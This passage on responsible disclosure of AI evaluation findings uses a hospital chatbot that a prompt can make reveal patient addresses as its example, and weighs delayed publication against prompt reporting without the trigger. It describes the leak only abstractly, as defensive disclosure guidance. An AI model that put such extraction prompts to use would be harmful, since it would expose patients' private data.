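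The timing of publication can protect patients too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines partly by whether a specific and feasible technical fix exists. If a prompt makes the hospital's hosted chatbot reveal addresses, the hospital can block the prompt or withdraw the chatbot, so a short delay in publication protects patients. If the hospital has already published the weights, no fix reaches the copies that others have downloaded. The evaluator should then report the leak promptly, so that patients know, but leave out the prompt that triggers it.
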